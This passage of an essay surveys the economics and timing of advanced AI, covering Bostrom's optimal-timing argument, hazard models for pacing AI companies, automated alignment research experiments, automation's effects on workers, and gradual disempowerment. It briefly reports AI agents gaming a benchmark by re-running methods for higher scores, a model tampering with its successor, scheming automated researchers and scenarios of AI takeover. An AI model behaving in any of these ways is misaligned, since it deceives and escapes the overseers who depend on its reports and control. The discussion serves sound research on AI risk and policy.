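So far extinction has counted only as eight billion deaths. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. On that view, delaying technology does harm because fewer people will enjoy its benefits, but extinction is far worse because it prevents all future lives. He estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He was considering a future of billions of years, so ten million years is less than 1 per cent of it.

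Bostrom's 2026 formula gives very different waiting times for humanity as a whole and for people alive today. For humanity as a whole, the danger of waiting is that something else wipes everyone out first, not that individuals die. If other threats have a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so each year (an illustrative figure), and superintelligence would remove them, m₀ is 0.1 per cent and m₁ is zero. If safety improves by a tenth a year, the highest acceptable risk is about 1 per cent. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, the best wait is about 29 years, compared with about eight months using Bostrom's death rate for people alive today.

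Jones found that if AI only makes people richer, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. This result assumes a choice between using the AI now and never using it. If a later, safer launch is possible, future generations can have the longer lives without the risk of launching now.

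In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he left out the analysis for future generations because of length. He doesn't claim that only the living matter. He also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and the paper itself says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

### Consent, distribution and children

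The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this disclaimer too convenient. In *Full speed ahead!*, he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to start by publishing the case made on behalf of people now alive, even though politicians might act on it. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström thinks "a solid majority of the world's population" should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, though he wouldn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban.

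Häggström also objects that most people would be baffled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. It would be paternalistic, he says, to tell them that they really want a longer expected lifespan. He gives no survey evidence, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill. But he is right that a calculation of life expectancy can't replace their own judgement.

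Bostrom considers people's concern for one another but expects its effects on when they want a launch to roughly cancel out. Grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and young people might want an earlier one for their parents' sake. His critics reply that this covers only relatives who are already alive. Many people also want their children to have children, and want humanity to continue after them. Bostrom counters that governments spend very little on distant generations. That shows people give the future less weight than the present, but not that they are indifferent to extinction.

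Another objection is that the models of both Jones, an economist, and Bostrom, a philosopher, count a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 20 per cent of people. Few would accept a plan to kill a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Yet anyone who cares about future generations should think the gamble on extinction is worse, since it might leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answers that killing people by lottery is morally different from letting technology advance, even at the same odds. This explains why the plan seems monstrous without showing that the gamble is acceptable.

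Bostrom has a stronger reply, which concerns who benefits. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel offers some support. The median expert expects 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, against 1.65 million if it is slow. But many of the forecasters doubted that new treatments would be the main cause of the fall, because poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high. The median expert also expects rapid AI progress to add little to growth in developing countries. If the benefits go mainly to the rich, the poor would share the risk of extinction but get few of the benefits meant to justify it.

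### The precautionary principle

Someone who distrusts these numbers might prefer a rule that needs fewer of them, usually the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, this is a good answer to people who want proof of danger before any regulation. But it doesn't settle whether a pause is cost-effective, so applying it still requires weighing costs and benefits.

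A stronger version of the precautionary principle requires anyone who wants to go ahead to prove that doing so is safe. The conditional prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* works this way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong principle, applied consistently, forbids everything, including inaction, because inaction has risks too. Bostrom makes the same point about AI when he writes that "the baseline is not safe". A ban could leave people exposed to a pandemic that better AI would have stopped, and its supporters couldn't prove that this wouldn't happen.

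In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower rule that avoids this problem. It tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end unacceptably.

The spread of the estimates suggests that the first condition holds, and extinction satisfies the third. But the cautious option must have a better worst case, and a pause would not remove every threat to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimates that, if AI progresses rapidly, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 15 per cent from any cause and 10 per cent from AI.

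The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy 25-year-old loses little from a two-year pause and can enjoy the benefits afterwards, whereas someone with a fatal illness may lose decades of life. Gardiner's rule therefore fits a short pause much better than an indefinite ban, because under a ban everyone now alive would eventually be in the same position as the person with the fatal illness.

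## Working out what a delay would achieve

For someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces that risk by as little as 0.6 percentage points. But if nobody uses the year to make models safer or write better rules, the risk won't fall and could even grow.

Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 "made little sense back then", because developers could have done little with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

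One reason to agree with Amodei about research is that a six-month pause in 2023 would have postponed all later models, including the first ones worth studying. It would not have widened the gap between those models and the first dangerous ones, which is the time alignment researchers can use. A delay now would widen that gap. But governments also need time to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate international agreements, and they could have started in 2023. Amodei himself counts public deliberation among the uses of extra time.

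The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) also treats time gained later as more valuable than time gained now. Its writers are confident that companies should slow down sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone they call the Automated Coder. They disagree about whether to slow down sharply today, but all of them want to try a moderate slowdown now so that governments and auditors learn how to manage one. A government that waits for the milestone might also recognise it too late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), accepts that Amodei has given a reason for optimism about safety research, but "not a number a regulator can rely on".

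### How a monthly risk adds up

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12. This is a probability of about 11 per cent, slightly less than 12 because the catastrophe can happen only once. A 75 per cent probability leaves a one-in-four chance of escape, so it corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39.

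Safety research lowers the cumulative hazard, but the probability of catastrophe falls by a smaller proportion. If the probability starts at 75 per cent, halving the hazard three times lowers it first to 50 per cent, then to 29 and then to 16.

### Why slowing down can add risk

In 2014 Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that respond differently to delay. A state risk lasts as long as the world remains in a vulnerable condition, so it accumulates with time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example. A step risk comes from a single dangerous transition, such as creating the first superintelligence, and waiting beforehand does not increase it.

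Gan applies this to AI companies. Running a model is a state risk, because every month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model is a step risk, because nobody yet knows how the new one will behave. In his model the hazard at any moment is

λ = (h + kv) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of running the current model, k is the danger per unit of capability gained, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard. If a company works at half speed, kv is half as large but lasts twice as long, so the total step risk is the same. The total state risk doubles.

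Suppose a company goes through three generations of model and keeps each for six months. Running them carries a hazard of catastrophe of 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent a month respectively, and each advance adds 0.05 to the cumulative hazard. Running the models contributes 0.21 and the advances 0.15, for a total of 0.36, which gives a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the company keeps each model for a year and learns nothing, the total is 0.57 and the chance is 43 per cent. The slower schedule is safer only if the knowledge gained in the extra time removes more than about 37 per cent of that 0.57.

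Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use similar reasoning to argue that people who care about long-term survival should usually want faster technological progress, because it shortens the time the world spends at each dangerous stage. They point out that if a catastrophe returned the world to its condition in 1924, people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

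Their argument holds only if technology eventually makes the world safer and everything affecting the risk speeds up together. They show why the second condition matters with a counterexample in which safety tools and policies improve over time regardless of how fast other technology advances. Speeding up the other technology can then turn an avoidable catastrophe into a certain one. A training limit that holds back capabilities while safety research continues is much closer to this counterexample than to their main case. Their reasoning is therefore an argument against limits that slow safety research as much as everything else.

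### Four ways to pace a company

The AI Futures Project offers the US government four options, running roughly from the easiest to the most demanding:

1. A temporary pause, during which companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leave little for improving capabilities.
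3. A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research. The example is nine months, far longer than Anthropic's 14-day wait.
4. A cap on the risk from each company, for example 1 per cent a month, as estimated by outside assessors.

A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the second option requires companies to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that secretly used chips meant for safety work to improve its product would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

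Fixed shares produce most of their delay early, at fairly low levels of capability. The project would prefer it later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with alignment. A cap on risk could achieve this, since it lets a company move quickly as long as it can show that its models are safe. It also rewards precautions other than slowing down, such as withdrawing a model that has tried to tamper with its successor. But a cap depends on the judgement of assessors, companies would put pressure on them, and, as Cotra warned, nobody has a settled way to measure this risk.

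A 1 per cent monthly risk of catastrophe is also high. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month for a year and a half, the combined chance of catastrophe would be 42 per cent.

That is close to the project's own example, in which companies moving at full speed take a year and a half to get from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. In the example, the cap reduces that chance to about 40 per cent. The project gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both how fast AI would advance and how hard alignment would be.

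Gan checked what some of these rules would do in that example if safety research achieved nothing. Minimum shares strict enough to delay the last milestone by a year would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule requiring older models for research would raise it by 16.8. A year-long pause at the start would instead lower it by 4.7 points, because the company's stock of chips would keep growing during the pause and the company would then move through the most dangerous stages more quickly. This result assumes that rapid advances are no riskier than the same advances spread out. If they are riskier, the rush after a pause could make things worse.

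### Whether a government can promise both safety and speed

Gan's main question is whether a government can cap the monthly hazard without delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months relative to full speed. The 12 months represent the time a rival country might need to catch up. At full speed, a company in his scenario uses half its computing power for capabilities, 5 per cent for safety and the rest for customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months.

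The ceiling is about 4.9 per cent a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, at which a catastrophe would come within 11 days on average. The rest follows in four steps:

1. The final model's hazard is about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research must therefore halve it about 5.8 times.
3. With all computing power devoted to safety research, one halving takes about 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months (using unrounded figures).
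4. The deadline allows 30 months: 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay.

Thirty months is enough time if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is less productive than that, no policy can keep both promises.

This is a minimum, because a company that devoted everything to safety would never build the final model. Gan therefore constructs a policy that includes both safety research and building the model. For the first year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. By the end of that year its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development schedule with an eighth of the total instead of half. The other seven-eighths go to safety research until the final model is ready.

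This policy fulfils both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At exactly 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the original scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services, and receive nothing for the first two and a half years. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, a milder version would also leave an 8 per cent risk, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent of the value.

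The fall from 75 to 8 per cent is weaker support for a delay than it sounds because, as Gan acknowledges, the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. He even derives the productivity of safety research from them, by calculating how productive it would have to be for a year's delay to cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. A month of research at the usual 5 per cent share would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The model therefore shows how productive safety research would need to be, but is not evidence that it is that productive.

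People who think 75 per cent is far too high can still use Gan's estimate of the required productivity, because it did not change when he reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 per cent and lowered the ceiling in proportion. A more serious problem is that he assumes everything learned from early models still protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge does not carry over to later models, his policy works only when research is more productive than the scenario assumes.

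The best time to pause also depends on how much knowledge fades. Under Gan's original assumptions, a year of extra safety research works best at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. Waiting helps if research becomes three times as productive by the end and half the early knowledge is lost. The best time to start is then about nine months in, but this leaves a risk of 27 per cent, only three points lower than starting at once. So the AI Futures Project's preference for extra time later is not obviously right, even if stronger models make research more productive. Amodei's claim about 2023 falls outside the model because the model begins only when AI can fully automate coding.

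Companies could also do more safety research without slowing down. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models a shift of computing power from customers to safety research that leaves capability research alone. In the same scenario, this shift cuts the risk from 75 to 51 per cent, and customers lose 11.5 per cent of their services during the 18 months of rapid development. If the risk starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. A government could require this shift without a delay, so any case for a delay should count only the further reduction in risk that the delay brings.

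### Waiting in order to learn

In Gan's model, the danger is known and shrinks with time. A delay might also help people learn whether the danger exists. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that speeds up growth in every sector but may turn out to be very harmful. If it does, some of the sectors that have already adopted it will be unable to go back.

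In their example there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is on its way. If it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without one is therefore mildly good news. After t years the remaining probability is

μ(t) = 0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

which falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology first where it could do least harm and then spread it as confidence grows. If it adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it adds 1.8 points, full adoption should take almost 60.

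Acemoglu and Lensman find that a more productive technology should spread more slowly, but only in sectors where the damage it could do would exceed what it produces. They assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. In sectors where the possible damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

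Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly, because part of the damage falls on other people. A tax on use can correct this if it varies by sector. A government that cannot set such taxes can still do some good by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date.

This supports limits on where people use AI much more than limits on training. In the model, the technology improves and society learns about its danger at rates that don't depend on how widely it is used. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that early use might teach people more, in which case it could be better to experiment in a few sectors. For loss of control, a further problem is that years without disaster from weak AI models are weak evidence about models strong enough to cause one.

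Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. People learn about a technology by scaling it up, which is dangerous because they cannot undo it, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. A company decides how far to scale, and it cares less about the harm, or more about the gains, than society does. The regulator sets an adaptive speed limit, a maximum level for each date that depends on what the regulator has learned by then. For example, the maximum rises in the second year if the first year's results are reassuring and stays where it is if they are alarming.

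Their main theorem concerns a speed limit that matches the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. No other combination of taxes and limits gives society a better worst case across everything the company might privately know and every difference in interests that the model allows. A company with no extra knowledge can do no worse than follow the regulator's path. If it knows more and goes slower than the limit, it must have seen some reason to worry. Society has even more reason to worry, so the company's caution helps everyone.

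A second theorem covers technologies with a finite number of possible levels. For these, only the adaptive speed limit both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it halfway through. This is useful because a company may expect a government to give in later.

The theorems make strong assumptions: that the technology is either good or bad, that nobody can reverse it, and that the company always knows at least as much as the regulator. They also assume that the regulator can see how far the company has scaled and enforce the limit completely. Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that a technology that harms society also harms the company, if less severely. A company that profited from the harm would have no reason to hold back, even if it privately knew the technology was harmful.

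The theorems also don't establish what speed is safe. Depending on what the regulator believes, the right speed limit could stop progress altogether or never slow anyone down. The theorems do support rules that respond to evidence, such as the AI Futures Project's cap on risk, over a pause that ends after six months regardless of the findings. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the same kind of policy remains best when waiting also gives people time to reduce the harm, as in Gan's model.

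### How productive safety research is

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which AI systems do the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave several AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People may face a similar problem when they supervise AI more capable than themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between their starting point and a model trained on correct answers. This took them a combined 800 hours of research and cost about $18,000.

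In August 2026, Anthropic published a broader test by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* covers ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open-weight model. The agents read earlier research, proposed methods, tried them and shared the results. Each method had about half an hour of training on one chip.

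The agents found methods that worked for all ten faults, including on tests they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

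The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while each winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. The fixes may also have had side effects. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by up to 12 points, and the check on general ability was too imprecise to rule out a similar fall there. The agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of their attempts, mostly by re-running the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, though none of the reported methods came from cheating.

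Another part of the study is more relevant to a delay, because it tests whether today's models could align their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 trained a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised that model's score on an alignment test to 65 per cent. The released version of Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's training, scored 72 per cent.

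These results suggest that safety research on known faults has become fast and cheap, which supports Amodei's view that time is worth more now than in 2023. Their implications for the hazard are much less clear. Closing 85 per cent of the deception gap equals halving the fault about 2.7 times. In Gan's scenario, with all computing power devoted to safety, that much protection would take about eight months. But the small models in the experiment could not have caused a catastrophe, and a fault that shows up in a test is not the same as one that leads to disaster. For far more capable models, the improvement from Mythos 5 to its successors in Anthropic's simulation is only about 1.4 halvings, even if none of it came from the models recognising the test.

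The hardest faults to fix may be those that no test yet measures, because agents have no score to improve. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the problem of scheming, in which the AI doing the research secretly works towards its own ends. The essay proposes starting with research that people can check by experiment, and using that research to develop better ways of checking the rest.

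Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow as the faults get harder. Some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers would need many long runs to see them reliably. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. For faults that an agent can fix in a weekend, more computing power for safety research may be enough, and a year's delay would add little. Faults that take weeks to observe are a better reason for a delay, because extra chips can run more trials at once but cannot shorten each trial.

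## Tracing how automation could harm workers and the economy

A model can cause a catastrophe by misbehaving or by obeying someone malicious, but it can also cause economic harm while doing what a law-abiding employer wants. The employer saves money and the economy produces more, yet many people may end up worse off.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually study automation by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of a nurse who draws blood, checks on patients, charts their vital signs and orders supplies. AI could take over the charting and ordering (automation) and help the nurse write discharge instructions faster (augmentation). It can't do other tasks, such as bathing a patient, and it may create new ones, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency.

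Workers as a group lose ground when machines take over tasks faster than new ones appear. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, express the net loss as

(1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d

where m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, d is how much of that work people actually do with AI, ψ is the fraction of this use that replaces a worker, and ρ is the number of new tasks for each one automated. Suppose AI affects 30 per cent of tasks, people use it for 40 per cent of that work, three-quarters of the use is automation, and one new task appears for every four that machines take. Workers then lose about 7 per cent of their tasks. If ρ were 1, they would lose none, however much work the machines took over.

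According to estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Korinek and colleagues use, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987. From 1987 to 2017, new tasks appeared at about half the rate of automation. Unemployment was nonetheless low in 2017, so a net loss of tasks doesn't have to leave people without work. Pay can adjust, and demand for the work people still do rises as the economy gets richer.

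How much workers gain in return depends on how good the machine is. If a company pays $100 for a task and a machine can do it for $95, the worker loses $100 of income and the economy gains only $5. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. If the machine costs $5, the economy gains $95, and some of that becomes demand for other people's work. Workers can therefore fare worse with mediocre AI than with excellent AI, provided the excellent AI leaves them something to do. This is a problem for proposals to protect jobs by freezing AI at its present level.

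### Workers who cannot borrow through the change

A laid-off bookkeeper who needs a year to retrain, and will then earn as much as before, loses one year's pay over her lifetime. If she could borrow against her future earnings, she could spread that loss over decades. But few banks would lend to her on those terms, so she has to cut her spending sharply while she is out of work.

In 2025 the economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi showed that automation is inefficient when displaced workers cannot get credit. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) summarises the reason: firms ignore the hardship they cause these workers. A firm compares only the wage with the cost of the machine. Competition is not the cause, since a firm with no competitors would make the same mistake.

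This matters more the longer people search for work. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues told 10,980 American adults that finding a job normally takes about three months, then asked how long someone displaced by AI would need to find one in a new occupation. The typical answer was about eight months. Changing occupation is also uncommon. Between 2010 and 2019, only about 10 per cent of unemployed managers and professionals who found work took a job outside office, sales and professional occupations.

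Credit would not solve everything, because some of the losses last. Displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 per cent less, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation. A loan can help someone through a bad year, but it can't make up for a permanent pay cut. On its own, workers' difficulty borrowing is a reason to automate more slowly, so that fewer people are looking for work at once, but not a reason to stop.

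### Customers whom no single firm misses

Laid-off workers are also customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask why firms that can see this would keep replacing them. Their model has N identical firms selling in one industry, and each firm chooses α, the share of its tasks to automate. The other symbols are:

- w, the wage for a task; c, the cost of having AI do it; and s = w − c, the saving.
- k, which measures how quickly automation gets harder. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs an extra kα.
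- λ, the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products.
- η, the share of lost pay that displaced workers replace through new jobs or benefits.
- ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, the spending that the industry loses for each automated task.

The firms split the industry's revenue equally. A firm that automates one more task therefore loses only ℓ/N in sales, and its rivals lose the rest. This is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. The firm keeps automating until the next task brings no further profit:

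s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms decided together, to make their combined profit as large as possible, they would count the whole of ℓ:

s − ℓ − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ)/k

Suppose the wage for a task is $100 and AI does it for $30, so the saving, s, is $70. Workers spend half their income in the industry and replace 30 per cent of any lost pay, so the spending the industry loses per automated task, ℓ, is 0.5 × 0.7 × $100, or $35. If k equals the wage, the firms would jointly do best by automating 35 per cent of their tasks. With five firms, each bears only $7 of the lost spending from a task it automates, so each automates 63 per cent. With very many firms, each bears almost none of it and automates 70 per cent.

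The same formulas give the effect on incomes, averaged over all the original tasks:

| | Tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Workers' income per task (originally $100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms decide together | 35% | +$6.10 | $75.50 |
| Five firms | 63% | +$2.20 | $55.90 |
| Very many firms | 70% | $0 | $51.00 |

In the last row the workers have lost almost half their income and the owners have gained nothing. Even if they know this in advance, each of the five firms does best by automating 63 per cent, whether or not the others hold back. If four of them agreed to act as one, they would automate 42 per cent, while the fifth would still choose 63.

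The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumptions. Few industries receive half of their workers' spending, and if λ is 5 per cent instead, the joint optimum rises to 66.5 per cent. Firms then overshoot it by only 3.5 percentage points, even when there are very many of them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model of one industry understates the damage, because layoffs anywhere reduce spending everywhere. That is fair, but a model of the whole economy must also include spending by everyone who gains from automation.

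The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. In an extension where they spend half of their profits there, five firms automate 58 per cent instead of 63, while very many firms still automate 70 and the joint optimum stays at 35. Owners' spending alone therefore changes little. Money still leaves the industry because the AI suppliers who receive the $30, and the engineers who fit the AI into the business, buy nothing from the industry. If everyone who received the money spent it as readily as the laid-off workers did, total demand would not fall and the trap would disappear.

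Automation would reduce total demand only if the people who gain from it spend less of the money than the people who lose it would have. This is plausible because richer people save more. But savings can also fund investment, and building a data centre creates demand, as a family's shopping does. A slump would last only if the extra savings went uninvested and governments and central banks failed to replace the lost demand.

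In the basic model, firms always sell everything they make, because the price falls until customers buy it all. Lost demand therefore makes goods cheaper, but the paper measures harm by profits and wages in money, so it doesn't count lower prices as a benefit. In the example, automating 70 per cent of tasks lowers the price of each unit by $24.50, which doesn't make up for the $49 that workers lose per task. Lower prices could matter much more if AI also produces more than the workers it replaces. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that such AI widens the gap, since firms automate further in the hope of taking customers from each other, but they acknowledge that their measure then understates what consumers gain.

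If the trap were operating, profits would fall in competitive industries while layoffs mounted. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet reached the scale this would require, and they call the trap "a structural vulnerability" rather than a present crisis. The mechanism is coherent, but nobody knows whether its effect would be large.

### A smaller share for workers

The third mechanism works even if demand holds up and everyone can borrow. When a machine replaces a worker, the whole wage for the task goes to the machine's owner, even if the employer saves very little. If this happens across the economy, it lowers the labour share, which is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. The labour share in the United States is about 60 per cent.

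Korinek and colleagues trace the effects of automation through three scenarios for the American economy at the start of 2030. In their model, AI directly affects only knowledge workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff), who make up about 62 per cent of the workforce.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
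| New tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

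In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five knowledge workers are unemployed. Across the whole workforce, the share is about one in eight, still above the peak after the 2008 financial crisis.

Workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent but the economy is a third larger. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, who receive 81 per cent more. Knowledge workers' total pay falls by 31 per cent, while electricians, builders and others whose work AI can't do gain nearly as much as knowledge workers lose. The economy gains almost three times what knowledge workers lose, which is enough to compensate them, but growth alone would not do so.

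These results depend on how quickly the economy can add capital, such as computers and the buildings that house them. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it and less is left for wages. Korinek and colleagues assume that the stock of capital grows by 3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its rental price. The average wage in the extreme scenario then ends up about 10 per cent higher than without AI. If the stock grows by only 1 per cent, the average wage ends up 9 per cent lower. Restricting new data centres could therefore hurt workers if AI kept spreading anyway.

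In the clearest case of growth that leaves workers worse off, Korinek and colleagues combine the capabilities of the substantial scenario with the heavy displacement of the extreme one, and assume that capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 per cent of what GDP would have been without AI. Restoring knowledge workers' income would take 84 per cent of the gain in output.

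Automation could also harm workers while unemployment stayed low. If employers in the extreme scenario could cut wages instantly, unemployment among knowledge workers would be only 2.6 per cent, but their wages would be 42 per cent lower than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would stay slightly higher than without AI, but 24 per cent of knowledge workers would be unemployed.

The model leaves out both of the other mechanisms. Layoffs in it can't reduce demand, and households can't run out of money because the model doesn't represent their saving decisions. A displaced worker who changes occupation immediately earns the full wage of the new one, although real workers often take a pay cut. These omissions make the scenarios look too mild. The model also excludes business cycles, financial crises, catastrophic risks, and advances in robotics that could erase manual workers' gains.

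Anthropic reports doubts in the opposite direction. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft questioned whether the exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The table shows what would follow from certain assumptions about AI and is not a forecast. Judging which assumptions are closest will require measurements of the labour market.

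The scenarios' inputs help show whether larger training runs cause the harm. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14 per cent of tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. If AI's reach stopped growing but people used it for 60 per cent of the work it affects, as in the extreme scenario, they would do 8.4 per cent of all tasks with AI, which falls between the modest and substantial scenarios. The 14 per cent is a conservative estimate of what current models can do. Much of the milder disruption could therefore come from existing models, while the extreme scenario needs more capable ones.

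### When nobody needs people's work

In all three scenarios the economy still depends on millions of workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if it did not, and argues that the harm could then be catastrophic as well as economic.

They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so even a dictator can't neglect the population completely. If AI did all this work, institutions would no longer depend on people. People without wages would also have less to spend, so their choices as consumers would have less influence.

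Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI companies with one that lives on oil revenue. A government with oil revenue needs little from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so it has less reason to listen to everyone else. One funded by AI companies might behave the same way. Automated police would remove another check, since human officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The oil comparison shows only a tendency, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

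This can happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone. Companies replace staff because their competitors do, and governments hand over decisions because rival governments do. The companies then spend some of their new wealth on lobbying against restrictions. People hand over too much because the systems are reliable, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point that AI systems must first earn trust is not reassuring.

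Redistribution would keep people fed but might weaken their political position, because they would depend on government payments while the government would no longer depend on taxing their work. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have little say in what happens. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

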